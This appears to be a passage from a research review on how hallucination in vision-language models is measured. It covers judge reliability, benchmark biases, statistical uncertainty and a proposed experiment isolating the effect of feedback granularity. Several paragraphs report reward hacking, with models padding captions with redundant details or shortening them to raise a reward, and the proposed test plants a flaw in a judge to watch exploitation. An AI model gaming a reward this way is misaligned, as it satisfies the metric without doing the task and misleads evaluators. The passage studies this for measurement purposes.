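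Yu and colleagues' annotators found hallucinations in 65.6% of answers from the larger LLaVA-RLHF model, while GPT-4 had flagged 57%. This gap of about eight answers is larger than many of the improvements papers report on this benchmark, so it matters when comparing methods.

Random mistakes by the judge mostly shrink the measured difference between two models, but mistakes that depend on style can create a difference where none exists. For example, a text-only judge may flag a true detail as a hallucination because the reference answer doesn't mention it. Suppose two models each hallucinate in 40% of answers, and the judge catches all of these. If it also wrongly flags 30% of one model's detailed correct answers and 5% of the other's brief ones, the reported rates are 58% and 43%, so the brief model appears 15 points better even though both hallucinate equally often.

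Recent audits found higher agreement. In *HALP* (2026), GPT-4 matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 answers, and in *PVFH-Bench* (2026), Qwen3.5-Flash matched blind human judgments on 95.5% of another 200. The second benchmark tests whether particular objects are present, which is easier to judge than a long description. Average agreement also doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes favour one model, so a paper that compares two training methods should report the judge's agreement with people for each trained model.

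### Benchmarks in use in 2025 and 2026

The older tests remain common. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) uses CHAIR, POPE and the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench, with GPT-4o as the judge. But more researchers now measure coverage as well as errors, partly because earlier gains often came with a loss of coverage. *Visual Attention Never Fades* (2025) measured both on CHAIR and found that existing methods mainly raised precision while lowering recall. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) reports the same pattern.

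AMBER is the most common choice in recent work on hallucination that measures both precision and recall. *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (2025) uses it alongside DetailCaps, which compares a caption's objects, attributes and relations with those in reference captions. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) takes precision from DetailCaps and recall from CAPability, which tests whether a caption mentions a given target. The paper warns against using CAPability to test for hallucination, because a wordy model mentions more targets and would look more accurate.

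| Benchmark | Measures errors | Measures coverage | What it can reward by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR, Object HalBench | Invented objects | No | Short descriptions |
| FaithScore | Facts of several kinds | No | Short descriptions |
| POPE | Presence of objects | Only for the objects in its questions | A habit of answering "yes" or "no" |
| MMHal-Bench | Several kinds, through a judge model | Partly, through informativeness | Evasive answers |
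| AMBER descriptions | Invented objects | Labelled objects | Lists of objects with little else |
| DetailCaps | Objects, attributes and relations | Yes | Similarity to captions that other models wrote |
| CAPability recall | No | Yes | Wordiness |

Readers need both the error rate and coverage, because a single score combining them can hide a change in either. *Beyond Saying Less* uses the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of mentioned objects that are real. Before training, 4.9% of the objects Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentioned on AMBER were invented and its coverage was 64.0%, which gives a score of 76.5. A model with twice that error rate and 73.2% coverage would score higher, at 80.8.

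Even together, the two figures don't show whether the text reads well. *BalCapRL* found that two newer caption tests, DCScore and CaptionQA, don't adequately measure linguistic quality, so it adds a third, CapArena, and reports answer length.

### How much could be chance

If a model hallucinates on a share $p$ of $n$ test questions, the standard error of that share is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

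In the RLHF-V ablation, giving extra weight to the corrected words lowered the rate from 57.5% to 55.5%, a difference of three answers out of 146. Each rate has a standard error of about 4.1 points. If the two rates are treated as independent, their difference has a standard error of about 5.8 points, nearly three times the observed gap.

Both models answered the same questions, so the exact uncertainty depends on how many answers changed. In the case most favourable to the weighting, it corrected three answers and spoiled none. Even if the two methods were equally good, three changes would all go the same way a quarter of the time, so the result is compatible with no effect.

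FGAIF's reduction from 60% to 36% on 96 questions is much less likely to be chance. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40}{96}+\frac{0.36\times0.64}{96}} \approx 0.07$$

The gap of 0.24 is about 3.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand comparisons. The two models therefore probably differ on questions of this kind, but the gap doesn't show why.

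The calculation also leaves out differences between training runs. If scores from repeated runs of each method had a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between single runs of two equally good methods would have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, however many test questions there were. *Beyond Seeing* acknowledges that it has no repeated runs, and neither ablation above reports any.

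Detecting a smaller difference between two models requires more test questions. For rates near 56%, a gap of 10 points equals two standard errors with about 200 questions per model, a gap of 5 points with about 800, and a gap of 2 points with about 5,000. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one usually reduces the number of questions needed.

### Other explanations for the gain

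If a model trained on segment labels hallucinates less than one trained on whole-answer labels, several other differences between the two training runs could be responsible.

The labels may come from different annotators, as in Yu and colleagues' comparison of their corrections with LLaVA-RLHF's rankings, and so may differ in accuracy. If 90% of the labels in one set are right and 70% in the other, right labels outnumber wrong ones by 80 percentage points in the first set and 40 in the second. Averaging out the mistakes then takes about four times as many labels from the second set. This would be true even if every label in both sets covered a whole answer.

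The answers may also come from different models, as they did in that comparison. The RLAIF-V experiment with human-written preferred answers showed how much the source of the answers can matter.

Finer feedback may separate kinds of error, as FGAIF's three reward models did, unlike its single coarse one. If most errors in the training data concern objects, a single reward model can predict its training labels well while largely ignoring colours and positions. Three reward models that each scored the whole answer for one kind of error could fix this without segment labels.

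The finer feedback may simply contain more information. *HalluScope* shows how much this can matter, although it gave feedback to finished models instead of using it in training. The models answered 733 questions and then revised their answers over four rounds:

| Feedback to the model | Qwen3-VL-8B: correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 68.8 |
| A general warning that the answer may be wrong | 76.8 |
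| Faulty words marked, with correction instructions | 77.6 |
| The same, with the type of error | 79.4 |
| The same, with an explanation of the error and how to correct it | 81.2 |

The general warning accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. Marking the faulty words added only six correct answers, well within sampling error. The most detailed feedback did best, but it could bring the model close to the right answer, as a human correction does. On AMBER, the most detailed feedback reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate from 33.3% to 20.5% without lowering coverage, so the extra information was useful, but the result doesn't show that the improvement came from using smaller units.

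Finally, the answers may differ in length, which can change the share of descriptions with an invented object even when each mention is equally reliable.

### Recent studies that come close

The best recent comparisons hold some of these factors fixed. *Beyond Seeing* tests whether weighting DPO by the severity of errors helps when the preference pairs stay the same. With 8,386 pairs and identical training settings, the hallucination rate on AMBER was 25.2% with plain DPO and 25.1% with the weight, a difference of one description. The weight applies to a whole answer, so this is weak evidence about segment labels, but it shows that using more of the available detail in the loss doesn't necessarily help.

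Two captioning studies test finer-grained judging. *AVCap* (2026), on video with sound, compares a reward based on up to 20 separate facts with a single score from 1 to 5, using the same 30-billion-parameter model. It finds that the fact-based reward consistently works better. Part of the improvement could come from the finer scale. When a judge gives every caption in a GRPO group a 4, all the advantages are zero, while a count of up to 20 facts would probably still separate the captions.

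Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, also judge claims individually and add up the results into one reward for GRPO. Their reward gives only half credit for true claims that a reference caption doesn't contain, and limits how many of these can count towards coverage. Without the limit, the model learned to pad its captions with correct but redundant details, so checking each claim didn't prevent reward hacking by itself.

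*Beyond Saying Less* comes closest to testing the effect of finer-grained rewards. All its reinforcement learning runs started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and used rewards based on the same object labels, so the judge and the information it had were the same throughout. GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, scored whole answers, while SCAPO scored each sub-sentence. The table shows the combined scores for accuracy and coverage.

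| Training | AMBER | COCO, original labels | COCO, labels used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 73.2 | 64.2 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 51.4 |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
| Dr. GRPO | 68.3 | 65.1 | 47.4 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 79.6 | 78.7 |

All three whole-answer methods did worse than the untrained model, and SCAPO did better. Its gain was 14.5 points with the kind of labels it had trained on but about 6 points with the others, so the smaller figure is a better estimate of general improvement. SCAPO also changed the reward and dropped GRPO's comparison of answers within a group, so its gain may not come entirely from finer feedback. Running GRPO on the sum of SCAPO's sub-sentence scores would show how much the placement of the reward contributes.

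*Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) measures errors in each quarter of a caption. Removing the reward for the middle of the caption raised the hallucination rate from 36.4% to 42.1% in the second quarter and from 34.4% to 40.8% in the third. Removing the reward for the end mainly harmed the last quarter. Better annotators or a generally stronger judge would not easily explain why the effects appear where the feedback was removed. A single checklist score for the whole caption also worked less well than rewards for separate items tied to evidence in the text.

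*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) examined reward hacking by tracking the reward, caption length and missing facts during training. When the whole caption received a single score, the reward rose quickly while captions became much shorter. Rewards based on differences between claims rose more slowly, and captions stayed longer. This supports the link between coarse rewards and hacking, but the model in the slower run may have had less time to exploit its reward. Comparing the runs at equal reward would address that.

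### An experiment that would isolate granularity

A clean test gives every version of the training the same answers and the same judgments, and changes only where the scores go.

1. Have the starting model describe 16,000 images, so that all training answers come from the model being trained.
2. Have one judge mark every sentence as true or false, with people checking a sample. Save these findings and don't collect any others.
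3. Give each true sentence +1 and each false one −2.
4. Train one version with each sentence's own score as the advantage of its tokens. Train another with the answer's average score on every token.
5. Train a third version with the sentence scores shuffled within each answer.

For one description, the three versions would receive these scores:

| Sentence | Segment scores | Whole-answer score | Shuffled scores |
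|---|---|---|---|
| A motorcycle stands at the roadside. | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| A woman is riding it. | −2 | 0 | +1 |
| The sky is clear. | +1 | 0 | +1 |

The shuffled version has as many scores as the segment version, and they are the same size, but they no longer show which sentence is wrong. If the segment version beats the whole-answer version but not the shuffled one, the gain may come from larger updates. If it beats both, knowing which sentence was wrong made the difference.

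All versions need the same number of updates, the same penalty for moving away from the reference model and the same number of learning-rate trials. The scores should be rescaled so that the average update is equally large, because positive and negative sentence scores cancel in the whole-answer version. Five runs of each version would show how much results vary by chance.

Training the models on the same answers also keeps the length of the training answers equal. The length of the trained models' own answers is a result of training, so evaluators should not force it to be equal. It is fairer to ask each model for descriptions of about 50, 100 and 200 words and compare error rates at the same coverage. People and a judge from another model family should score the models' answers on at least 1,000 new images for false claims, coverage and needless refusals.

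Repeating the test with 1,000 and 4,000 training answers would show whether finer labels reduce the amount of data needed or achieve something that more whole-answer labels cannot. Under the theory of whole-answer rewards, the gap between the two kinds of label should shrink as the data grow, at least when the data are varied.

Researchers can test for reward hacking by giving the judge a deliberate flaw, such as never flagging a wrong colour. Training on fixed answers limits how far a model can exploit the flaw, so this test should use reinforcement learning, with each model generating new answers. If the model trained on segment scores starts guessing colours sooner than the one trained on whole-response scores, finer feedback has helped it exploit the judge's mistakes faster, as well as learn faster from the judge's correct findings.

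### A checklist for papers and model reports

- Look for coverage and answer length next to the error rate. Without them, a lower rate may only mean that the model says less.
- Turn percentages into numbers of answers. For a rate near one half, the standard error is about $50/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has one about 1.4 times as large.
- Find the comparison with coarse feedback, and check that it used the same answers, judge and starting model.
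- Check whether the finer feedback also supplied correct answers, captions or types of error.
- Find out whether the loss treated the segments separately or the method added their scores into one reward.
- Check whether the judge in the final test also supplied the training reward, and how often it agreed with people about each model.
- Count the training runs behind each figure.
- Treat before-and-after scores without an ablation as evidence about the model only. Many model reports give nothing else, and such scores can't show which part of the training helped.
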